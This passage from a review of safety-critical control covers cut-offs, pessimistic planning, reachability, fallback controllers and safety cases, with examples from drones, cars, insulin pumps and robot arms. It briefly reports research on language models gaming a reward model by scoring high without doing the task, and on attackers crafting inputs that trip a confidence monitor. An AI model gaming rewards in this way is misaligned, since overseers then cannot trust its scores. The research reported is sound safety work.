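Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the most serious penalties multiplied by ten. As α increased, the average loss from Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply, while their own method stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. But with these penalties, their rule is to order more tests for every patient when α is above 0.06, whatever the X-ray shows. For a patient whose set contains only "normal", taking no action scores 100α, while ordering more tests scores 6. The other actions also score worse than testing at high α.

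They also ran a toy driving test on street photographs, in which the model had to detect obstacles close ahead, to the left and to the right. Their rule less often chose actions that would cause a collision than Risk-Averse Calibration did. Each photograph involved one isolated decision, so the test did not measure how an action would affect what the car faced next.

### Planning by the most pessimistic model

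Another way to be cautious is to consult several models and plan for the most pessimistic. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks on recordings of expert drivers. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan in the present scene. The planner takes the lowest estimate for each plan and chooses the plan whose lowest estimate is highest. Here is an invented example with scores out of 10:

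| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Swerve right | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Slow down in lane | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |

Swerving left has the best average score, although one network scores that plan as very unlike an expert's. The pessimistic planner slows down in its lane, which all three networks score as tolerable. A cut-off on disagreement would only have raised an alarm here, whereas the planner uses the disagreement to choose a plan.

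Filos and colleagues compared planned paths with real drives in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, a single network's path ended 8.2 metres from the real one on average, and the pessimistic planner's ended 7.5 metres away. Some of this gain did not come from pessimism, because planning by the most optimistic network in the ensemble also reduced the distance, to 7.9 metres. These distances measure resemblance to a human driver rather than safety. The pessimistic approach also did better than earlier methods in simulated driving scenes unlike the training data, but they claim recovery from only "some distribution shifts". One version still uses a cut-off as a last resort, with the car requesting help from a human driver if it is too uncertain to find a safe plan.

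Taking the lowest estimate is the extreme form of this approach, and one badly trained network can make the planner reject a good plan. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR over the networks as a less extreme alternative. *UNIQ* (2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from each action's value, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans for the worst case within a set of plausible values.

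### A predicted danger for each insulin dose

A controller can also learn to predict the danger of each action directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, did this for a simulated insulin pump. Every three minutes, their Risk-Gated controller considers several doses. For each dose it predicts a danger ρ, between 0 and 1, that blood glucose will soon become unsafe. Five networks also estimate the dose's long-run benefit. If Q⁺ is the highest of the five estimates and Q⁻ the lowest, the dose's value is

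(1 − ρ) × Q⁺ + ρ × Q⁻.

The controller rules out any dose with a predicted danger above 0.25 and gives the remaining dose with the highest value. If every dose is above 0.25, it gives the one with the lowest predicted danger. Suppose a small dose has estimates from 4 to 10 and a danger of 0.1, and a larger dose has estimates from 2 to 11 and a danger of 0.24. Their values are 9.4 and 8.8, so the controller gives the small dose even though the larger one has the highest single estimate.

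The formula is less pessimistic than it looks, because it equals the midpoint of Q⁺ and Q⁻ plus (½ − ρ) times the gap between them. Since ρ is at most 0.25 for any dose that passes the limit, more disagreement between the networks raises the dose's value, the opposite of its effect in the planner of Filos and colleagues. In an unfamiliar situation where the networks disagree but the predicted danger stays low, the controller would rely mostly on the most optimistic network. Protection therefore depends on the danger estimate and on the limit of 0.25, which is itself a fixed cut-off. When Liu and colleagues raised that limit, low blood glucose became substantially more common, while changing the number of networks made little difference.

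They trained the controller for 30 days on each of ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, then tested it on the same patients for 14 days. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose was within, below and above the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL.

| Controller | Adults: in range | Below | Above | Adolescents: in range | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
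| PID (standard feedback control) | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| PPO (ordinary trial-and-error learning) | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO (PPO adapted for safety) | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| POMDP (planning over hidden states) | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

Risk-Gated kept glucose in range for the largest share of time in both adults and adolescents, and needed about a tenth of the POMDP planner's computing time. But adults spent about 60 minutes a day below the range with Risk-Gated, compared with 27 minutes with Safe-PPO, and low glucose can quickly become an emergency. POMDP did slightly better than Risk-Gated on low glucose in adolescents, and high glucose was least common with PID in both groups. Risk-Gated's lead over PID in time in range among adults was only 1.6 percentage points, while results for individual patients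 had a standard deviation of 12 points or more.

The predicted danger had a correlation of 0.998 with the danger calculated afterwards. However, both calculations used the same formula, first with the predicted next glucose reading and then with the actual one, so this was not an independent test of medical harm. The virtual patients ate four meals a day at roughly fixed times, and a separate set of hard rules blocked insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the danger estimate would work without those rules, or with a new patient who skips a meal.

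### Training a language model to fall back

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, build the fallback into the policy. During training, the reward is 1 for a success, *c* for a fallback and 0 for an error. By Chow's rule, the best policy attempts the task when its chance of success is above *c* and otherwise falls back. The model must learn when to fall back without computing a separate score.

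Ordinary training often failed to find this policy. In a maze with a difficult goal and an easily reached safe square, a fallback reward of 0.3 or more soon made the model go to the safe square every time. With a reward of 0.1, it almost never did. Once a model nearly always falls back, it rarely succeeds, so training has few successes to reinforce. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error).

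The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this objective keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. It also makes the switch gradual. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a problem and cannot tell which attempts will succeed. With *c* = 0.8, the expected reward is highest if the model never tries. The new objective is highest if it tries 22% of the time, and it then makes an error in 20% of all runs. This stops the model from always using the fallback, but it would be a bad trade-off if each error could injure someone.

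The researchers trained one small language model on mathematics, with a sentence in each prompt setting one of five levels of caution. The boldest was "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and the most cautious was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, switching from the boldest to the most cautious reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of runs to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At the most cautious level, the model was right in at most about 18% of runs, so at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong.

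Caution learned from mathematics partly carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark of questions about history, medicine and other topics, about 45% of them unanswerable, the F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as the stated caution increased from the second-lowest level to the highest. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. A standard model of the same size scored 0.59. But a model that declined every question would score roughly 0.62, so 0.68 is only modest evidence of good judgement.

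A fallback reward can also improve success. In Minesweeper, a language model trained with *c* = 0.5 solved 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for one trained without a fallback reward. The model without it made more errors late in the game, when it earned nothing for a safe move that left the board unfinished. Falling back was easy in this game, though, because the model could always waste a turn by choosing an already open square.

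### When the risk estimates are wrong

An unfamiliar input can corrupt the risk estimates in all these methods as easily as it corrupts an uncertainty score, but CVaR allows for some error. *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the highest average cost possible when each outcome's probability can be multiplied by at most 1/β. For the worst tenth of outcomes (β = 0.1), the collision probability in the first example can rise from 0.02 to 0.2, which again gives a cost of 20. *RAP* (2022) concludes that a robot using CVaR gains some protection against an inaccurate model.

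That protection is limited to a factor of ten. If the drone's model gives a crane only a 0.0002 chance of being an obstacle, CVaR raises it to 0.002. With a collision penalty of 100, flying on then has a penalty of 0.2, far below the penalty of 3 for a cautious manoeuvre. An outcome with a stated probability of zero stays at zero. Pessimism over an ensemble fails in the same way if all its members make the same mistake.

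Risk estimates can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, examined game-playing agents that predict a whole distribution of future scores for each action. He looked for situations in which an agent's predictions implied that its two best actions differed in risk as well as in average score. He then restarted the game from each situation 2,000 times per action to measure the actual outcomes. Across three types of agent and three simple games, these tests refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted differences in risk and confirmed almost none. Choosing by the predicted CVaR in those situations ranged from helpful to significantly worse than chance. Neither ensembles nor recalibrating the predictions solved the problem.

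These agents mostly reported risks that were not there, so the experiment is stronger evidence of false alarms than of missed dangers. The method worked in a control task where the agent could see the size of each gamble. There, the test confirmed 97% of the claimed differences, and choosing by CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time. Prasad recommends checking uncertainty estimates against real outcomes at the decisions where the system uses them, because estimates that fit well on average can still be wrong at those decisions.

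Cautious training can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines language models that learn first from recorded data and then from a reward model, which scores their answers. The paper reports that, contrary to what designers usually assume, staying closer to the original behaviour in the first stage does not make the second stage safer when unfamiliar answers let a model earn high scores without doing the task well.

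### Caution that stops the system

The opposite objection is that a pessimistic system may do nothing useful. In the first example, the CVaR of proceeding rises to 100 as β approaches zero, however small the chance of a collision, so the car never proceeds. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in navigation tests where a simulated robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two standard safe-learning methods had average safety costs of 6 and 26, compared with 37 for Risk-Gated, but their average rewards were slightly below zero, compared with 5.4 for Risk-Gated. The ordinary learner had an average reward of 11.4 and a safety cost of 110. Liu and colleagues rank methods by reward divided by cost, which favours Risk-Gated, but someone who considered each hazard very serious could reasonably prefer a robot that hardly moved.

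Designers can make the system less cautious by choosing a larger β, a softer way of combining an ensemble or a smaller reward for falling back. These settings are also fixed before deployment, but unlike an uncertainty cut-off, they express an attitude to risk, which can stay the same while the consequences of acting and stopping change. This only helps if the system estimates those consequences correctly in each situation.

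### What simulators leave untested

Several of these methods depend on simulators, where failures do no harm. The Risk-Gated controller learned what is dangerous from safety violations in virtual patients, and the Minesweeper model learned by hitting mines. A real car or insulin pump can't collect failures this way, so its danger estimates have to come from a simulator, near misses or other people's accidents. Prasad's check also requires restarting the same situation thousands of times, which is impossible on a road.

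Experimenters also decide what counts as harm. Kiyani and colleagues used AI assistance to draw up their table of medical values, and Wang and Dobriban got quite different results when they changed the penalties. Evidence from real operation would be more convincing but slower to collect. To be 95% confident that an action causes a serious accident less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 independent uses under comparable conditions without such an accident.

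## Allowing only actions that keep a safe way out

A policy that always takes the least risky action can still steer a drone into a position where every action is bad, such as low over a wide road with a failing camera. Other methods restrict the system while it still has good options. They let it choose only from a safe-action set, the actions that leave it able to stay out of danger afterwards. Some of these methods prove that an action belongs in the set, while others only predict it.

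### Three ways to find the safe actions

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. In each step it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step or keep it the same, and it then moves forward at the new speed. At a speed of 3, braking as hard as possible moves it 2 metres, then 1, then 0, so it needs 3 metres to stop. From a speed of *v* it needs *v*(*v* − 1)/2 metres. If the wall is *d* metres away, the space left after the hardest possible braking is

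*V* = *d* − *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

Once *V* is negative, a collision is unavoidable, even though it hasn't happened yet. A car 5 metres from the wall at a speed of 3 has these choices:

| New speed | Distance to wall after the step | Distance needed to stop | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only braking is in the safe-action set. A check of only the next step would also have allowed the other two actions, since neither hits the wall immediately.

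For other systems, let *m*(*s*) be the safety margin in state *s*, which is negative if *s* is itself a failure. The value then satisfies

*V*(*s*) = the smaller of *m*(*s*) and the highest *V*(*s*′) that any action can reach,

where *s*′ is the state after the action. In the words of Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, *V* is how close the robot comes to failure "despite its best efforts". Engineers can calculate it on a grid if only a few variables describe the state. With 100 grid points for each of ten variables there would be 10²⁰ points, so researchers often train a neural network to approximate *V* instead. An approximation no longer proves that an action is safe.

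A control barrier function is a function *h* that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The system may take only actions that keep *h* from falling too fast, for example by more than 20% of its current value in one step. If the car uses *V* as its barrier function, it may hold a speed of 3 only while it is at least 18 metres from the wall. Reachability alone would let it hold that speed until it is 6 metres away. The barrier makes the car slow down earlier and more gradually, and checking an action takes little computation. However, it is hard to find an *h* for which some permitted action always exists.

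The third approach starts from a backup controller that engineers have already verified. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and then the verified one takes over. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) summarises this architecture and related methods. An action counts as safe if the backup controller could still keep the system safe from the state the action leads to. If a car's backup controller brakes more gently than the car can, this test will reject some actions that harder braking would make safe.

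All three methods need an accurate estimate of the state. If a camera model supplies the distance to the wall, an unfamiliar image can make *V* wrong, just as it can with an uncertainty score.

### Planning for the loss of the camera

The 2022 research agenda on unfamiliar inputs in robotics called for engineers to design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller designed this way. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

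They divide a robot's measurements into two groups. The camera model estimates the full state, normally within a stated error bound, but its error on an unfamiliar image could be any size. The other sensors, such as those for speed and tilt, always work but cannot show where the drone is.

The controller needs a recovery set, which is a set of safe states with a recovery policy that keeps the robot inside the set. The policy must use only the reliable sensors and work under any disturbance within known limits. For a drone, one recovery set is every state in which it is standing still on safe ground. The recovery policy is to leave the motors off, which doesn't require detecting obstacles.

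At every step the controller makes two plans. The first pursues the task and can use the camera. The second is an escape plan, which uses only the reliable sensors. It must bring the drone to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and keep it safe on the way, for every permitted gust of wind and every camera error within the bound. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the drone's next action is always the first step of an escape. If the monitor raises an alarm at the following step, the drone carries out the rest of the escape plan, which it calculated while the camera still worked.

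Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then stays safe indefinitely if a pair of plans exists at the start and the monitor raises the alarm by the first step at which the camera error exceeds its bound. Designers choose the bound. A wider bound makes the robot more cautious in ordinary operation, because its plans must allow for larger errors, while a narrower one triggers the escape more often.

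In a simulation, the two-plan controller flew a drone across a road, where landing is dangerous. If the camera failed, the drone had to land because it could no longer tell where it was, and wind could push it sideways at about 0.33 metres per second. The controller first slowed the drone and kept a landing on the near side within reach. It crossed only after finding a path from which the drone could reach the far side if the camera failed. Another controller flew normally and calculated a fallback only after the failure, using the last good position estimate. By then no safe landing was within reach, and the drone came down on the road.

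This test assumed perfect detection of camera failures, so a better uncertainty score or cut-off would not have saved the second drone. The problem was its position when the alarm came. The drawback of the two-plan controller is that the drone slows down before every such road, even on the great majority of flights, when the camera never fails. If a road were too wide for an escape from the middle, the drone would not cross it.

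### Calibrating the monitor on failures

In practice the monitor is imperfect, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate it with a conformal method. The method works with any anomaly score, although a poor score will cause many false alarms. Engineers first run the robot in its new setting with equipment that measures the true state. For each run in which the camera error exceeds its bound, they record the anomaly score when it first does so. They use only one score per run because successive images are too closely related to count as independent examples.

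Suppose the camera model fails in 39 calibration runs, and the engineers use the third-lowest of the 39 scores as the cut-off. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score has a 3 in 40 chance, or 7.5%, of falling below the cut-off, by the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. Zhang set the cut-off for the simulated power network in a similar way, using cases where the learned controller did badly.

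For the whole system, Sinha and colleagues prove that

probability of staying safe throughout a run ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(*n* + 1) − *D*,

where δ is the chosen miss rate and *n* is the number of failures in the calibration runs. With δ = 0.075 and *n* = 39, the first three terms give 90%. *D* is the penalty for any shift since calibration. It is the same 0-to-1 measure of difference that Barber and colleagues use, applied to the true state, the camera estimate and the anomaly score at the moment of failure. If *D* is 0.3, the guarantee falls from 90% to 60%.

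*D* is zero if the conditions stay the same and the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect monitor. Otherwise, bounding it tightly requires further assumptions. For kinds of failure that never occurred in calibration, *D* can be as large as 1, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee therefore covers inputs unlike the training data only if they resemble the calibration data. Sinha and colleagues imagine a company that trains an aircraft on American runways and makes some trial runs in Europe before operating there.

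The method also needs enough examples of failure in its calibration data. To guarantee a risk of at most 10% without raising the alarm every time, engineers need at least ten failures. They need 100 for a risk of 1% and 1,000 for a risk of 0.1%. Collecting these is feasible in a simulator but slow and possibly dangerous with a real aircraft.

Sinha and colleagues tested the full system in a flight simulator, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of a second network trained on the same images.

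The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. At a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs in which the fallback was triggered would otherwise have failed. False alarms, in which the aircraft stopped although the camera error stayed within its bound, were close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%.

These are very good results for a fixed cut-off on unfamiliar inputs, but the test was favourable in two ways. The 900 test runs came from the same mix of weather and lighting as the 100 calibration runs, so *D* was zero and the test did not measure how the system performs under a further shift. Stopping was also always possible and counted as safe, which might not be true on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. The method also cannot resume normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the trip.

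### Steering away from the unfamiliar

The escape plan in Fallback-Safe MPC depends on a formula for how the drone moves. Many tasks, such as pulling a block out of a wobbly tower, have no such formula. Robots can instead learn a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short internal description and predicts how each action will change it. Reachability analysis can then run entirely on these predictions.

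Seo and colleagues show how this can fail. They trained a world model on images of a small simulated car but left out all examples of the car entering one of two danger zones. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that zone, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. Reachability analysis based on these predictions would classify driving there as safe.

Their system, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of five or ten small networks also predicts the result of each action, and the uncertainty score *u* measures how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. This isolates epistemic uncertainty. If *m* is the margin from known failures, the new margin is

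the smaller of *m* and κ(ε − *u*),

where ε is the cut-off on uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the robot is in a known failure or if *u* exceeds ε. Reachability analysis with this margin marks as unsafe any state from which the robot can no longer avoid a known failure or an unfamiliar prediction. In operation, UNISafe passes on the task policy's action if the predicted next state has a high enough *V*, and otherwise substitutes the action that best preserves safety. It can therefore intervene several steps before the robot reaches anything unfamiliar, whereas an ordinary cut-off only reacts on arrival.

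Seo and colleagues set the cut-off ε by conformal calibration on familiar runs alone. With their usual settings, at least 95% of new familiar runs should have uncertainty below ε for at least 95% of their predictions. This limits false alarms but not failures to flag unfamiliar inputs, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar cases.

They then tested how much the choice of cut-off matters. The simulated car had to avoid a region that never appeared in 1,000 training runs, and they compared UNISafe's result for each state with the exact answer from a grid calculation.

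| Cut-off | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares. Raising the cut-off by 0.3 made the system accept more than half of the unsafe states, while lowering it by the same amount mainly caused extra interventions. A low cut-off is therefore the safer choice when engineers are unsure. But UNISafe remains exposed to changes in conditions that shift all the uncertainty scores at once. If every score fell by 0.3, the effect would be much the same as raising the cut-off by 0.3, even though nobody had chosen to raise it.

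The type of score also matters. With a calibrated cut-off, a detector that scored the predicted state without the action that led to it recognised just 56% of unsafe states. When the world model wrongly predicts that the car has jumped to a familiar place, that place looks normal on its own.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions.

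| Protection | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a score that mixes both kinds of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe roughly halved the failures, from 41% to 20%, but raised the share of unfinished runs from 1% to 8%. About half of the reduction in failures came from treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. The mixed score led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished, so isolating epistemic uncertainty mainly prevented needless interventions. Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system, because both the world model and *V* are learned, and a prediction can be familiar and still wrong.

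They also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data were 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. A person steering the arm by remote control could tilt and slide blocks freely, and the filter intervened when a movement threatened the tower. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. Fewer of these toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures. A replayed sequence doesn't adapt to the filter's corrections as a person would, so the failure rate with a human operator could be quite different.

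### Preparing the fallback in advance

A recovery set such as "landed on safe ground" still requires someone to specify which ground is safe. In an unfamiliar city this may depend on current conditions, since a flat roof is a poor landing place if the building is on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses large vision and language models to make such judgements. These models are too slow to use in an emergency, so the system, FORTRESS, queries them during normal flight and stores the answers.

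One model uses a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs" to mark possible landing places in the camera image. Another lists kinds of hazard, such as high temperature or people nearby. A faster model compares descriptions of the surroundings with each hazard. It classifies a place as dangerous if its description is closer to the hazard than nearly all descriptions from safe operation are. Each hazard therefore has its own calibrated cut-off. This let a four-legged robot on a construction site distinguish a harmless ladder from a person standing on one.

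On a real drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing hazards took 4 to 16 seconds. After the alarm, checking for hazards took 0.01 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a drone would fly 58 metres in the time it took to find landing places, but only 13 metres in the time it took to plan a path.

The hazard checks were less reliable than the timings. On the construction site, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 depending on which model compared the descriptions. Asking slow reasoning models directly gave 0.64 to 0.87. FORTRESS also relies on the monitor's alarm and does not restrict the flight beforehand. It could therefore receive the alarm when no suitable roof is within reach, unlike the drone that waited before crossing the road. It also searches for a path using cameras and depth sensors, which may be what has just failed.

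### Learned recovery and a proved fallback

Engineers who have no verified backup controller can instead train a policy to recover from danger. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a recovery policy on recordings of people steering a robot arm away from near-failures. While the robot learns a task by trial and error, a separate network estimates the risk of each proposed action and how little evidence supports that estimate. If either number exceeds its cut-off, the recovery policy takes over until the task policy proposes acceptable actions again.

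In one task, a real robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector. During three hours of training, it caused an average of 15 unsafe events, such as pressing too hard, compared with 35 under an existing method that used the same recovery policy but considered only predicted risk. Its final success rate was also higher (83% against 68%). In two simulated tasks, unsafe events fell by 13% and 30%.

Both cut-offs stayed fixed after calibration on 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Moving both by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task, which suggests the exact values matter less here than in UNISafe. However, Shithil and Liu report this result only for success, not for the unsafe events the cut-offs are meant to prevent. They offer no formal guarantee, and early in training the robot sometimes switched back and forth repeatedly near the edge of failure.

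Malaniya and colleagues do offer a guarantee, but of a different kind. Their wrapper combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal and stays there, though perhaps slowly. The learned policy estimates how promising the current state is, and it may act when this estimate exceeds its previous record by a fixed amount. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts, unless the wrapper randomly selects the learned policy, which it does with a probability that shrinks over time.

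The proof works because the learned policy acts only a finite number of times. If the estimate starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and must improve by at least 1 each time, it can improve at most 100 times. If the chance of a random turn starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value at each step, the expected number of random turns is at most five. After some point the fallback controller acts alone, so the combination reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback controller.

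This guarantee holds even if the learned estimate is badly wrong, so it is unusually robust to unfamiliar inputs. But it covers only reaching the goal. Malaniya and colleagues point out that the wrapper does not prevent the system from breaking safety limits along the way. The wrapper also needs a fallback controller that works from wherever the learned policy leaves the system, and a drone without its camera may not have one.

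### When no action qualifies

Sometimes the set of safe actions is empty. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at a speed of 5. It needs 10 metres to stop, so every action leads to a collision. If it brakes at once, it hits the wall at a speed of 2, but if it holds its speed for one more step, it hits at 4. A system that only sorted actions into safe and unsafe would treat both the same. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it would not brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash entirely. Choosing the action with the highest *V*, even when *V* is negative, avoids the problem in the wall example. Risk-Gated control does something similar when it gives the insulin dose with the lowest predicted danger.

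A better approach is to keep the set from becoming empty. In Fallback-Safe MPC, the previous escape plan remains valid for one more step, so if the planner finds no new pair of plans, the robot can carry out the old escape plan. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to robots of different shapes. The system proposes up to 16 short sequences of actions. A learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a shield of ordinary geometric and physical rules rejects any that break a limit. One rule requires the robot to be able to stop safely after the part of the sequence it is about to carry out.

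If the shield rejects every proposal, the robot works through four steps:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last state in which some action qualified.
3. Plan again, with more proposals and a shorter time horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over.

The first step should always be available, so the other three make sense mainly as ways to get a stopped robot moving again. This order is sensible for a machine that is safe when stationary. The Cruise car, for example, did further harm by moving after it had stopped. Asking a person last also limits the kind of demand on staff that Waymo faced in the blackout.

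Zhong and colleagues, who work for a robotics company, tested the system on simulated household tasks, with 600 attempts for each version. The shield alone reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 18% to 4%, but increased the share in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. Adding the learned ranking reduced collisions to 3% and getting stuck to 9%. With a simpler shield that checked only the next step for collisions, 11% of attempts had one. Collisions can still happen with the full shield because its guarantee covers only hazards in the robot's map and physical model, which would not include a glass door that the depth sensor misses.

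The other systems also have last resorts. FORTRESS tries the next type of landing place on its list and records which hazard ruled out the previous one. Seo and colleagues add a rule that halts the robot and calls a person if even the safest action has an uncertainty above ε. In the Jenga test, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. An arm bolted to a table can halt easily, but a drone in the air has no equivalent option.

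### What the remaining cut-offs decide

Nearly all these systems still contain fixed cut-offs, but a false alarm is less dangerous when a safe way out is already available. In Fallback-Safe MPC, the cut-off decides when the drone lands, and the planner has already made sure that it can land safely. If the cut-off is too low, the operator loses a delivery. With an ordinary cut-off, the same false alarm could make the drone land on the road. A cut-off that is too high is still dangerous, because the drone won't use its escape plan if the alarm never comes.

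UNISafe's cut-off has more influence because it sets where the safe region ends, which affects every later choice. This is why an error of 0.3 did so much damage. The shield that Zhong and colleagues use also has fixed limits, but they are quantities engineers can measure for each robot, such as stopping distance and sensor noise. A new camera scene doesn't change a robot's stopping distance, though a wet floor might. In the wrapper, the required improvement affects how often the learned policy acts but not whether the system eventually reaches its goal.

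Planning a way out therefore protects against a dangerous fallback much better than against a confident error. If the construction crane gets a low anomaly score, a drone with Fallback-Safe MPC will fly into it even though it has a safe landing plan. A shield that checks a depth sensor's readings against the planned path might still stop the drone, provided the sensor detects the crane's thin steel struts.

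## How engineers and safety standards justify a cut-off

Before a safety-critical system goes into use, its makers usually have to convince a regulator or a customer that its cut-off is acceptable. They often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

### From a hazard to a number

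For a simple robot, engineers can derive the cut-off directly from the hazard. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Engineers can turn this requirement into a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. They can't write such a rule for camera images, because no limit on pixel values corresponds to "do not hit a pedestrian". They therefore have to monitor the model that interprets the image, and most research tries only to detect when that model is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues would use the hazard analysis to focus on dangerous errors, since missing an obstacle may be dangerous only at certain speeds and distances.

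Hodge and colleagues want a detector's requirements to be measurable, for example a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, consider the cut-off itself a poor requirement. They describe two ways of computing confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but with different cut-offs, about 0.7 and about 0.9. They would instead limit the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and set a minimum for the share it accepts and gets right. On the delivery drone's test route, these shares were 4.7% and 89.3%. Engineers then look for a cut-off that meets both limits, and must look again whenever they retrain the model.

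A system can also have several cut-offs that trigger progressively stronger reactions. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add artificial haze and blur to photographs of road signs and measure a classifier's accuracy at each level. They then train a second network to predict that accuracy from the image. In their example, the car drives normally if the predicted accuracy is above 70%, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person below 40%. A false alarm near the upper cut-off therefore only limits the car's speed. However, the second network learns only about the kinds of damage that engineers thought to simulate, so it may not predict low accuracy for a sharp photograph of an unknown sign.

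### Choosing the reaction

Most studies of monitors don't cover what the system should do after an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues found that complex systems usually hand control to a person, which can be hazardous if there is little time, or brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. They also describe ways to improve the model's output, such as using software to remove fog from an image or switching to a backup sensor. A model that cannot tell a car from a truck could answer "vehicle", which may be enough to plan a safe path. These remedies require the system to identify the kind of problem it has, because a sharper image of a crane, for example, doesn't help a model that has no class for cranes.

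Hodge and colleagues add that some alarms need a faster reaction than others. If the lights fail in a warehouse, a robot has to react at once. If crops slowly grow taller around a farm robot, its engineers may need to retrain the model and the detector, and revise the safety case.

Bloomfield and colleagues list both "overzealous guards" and guards that are not sensitive enough among the faults that can make the wider system unsafe. They also warn that an attacker could design inputs that push the confidence score past the cut-off, forcing the system to stop or run in a degraded state.

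### Measuring what a monitor achieves

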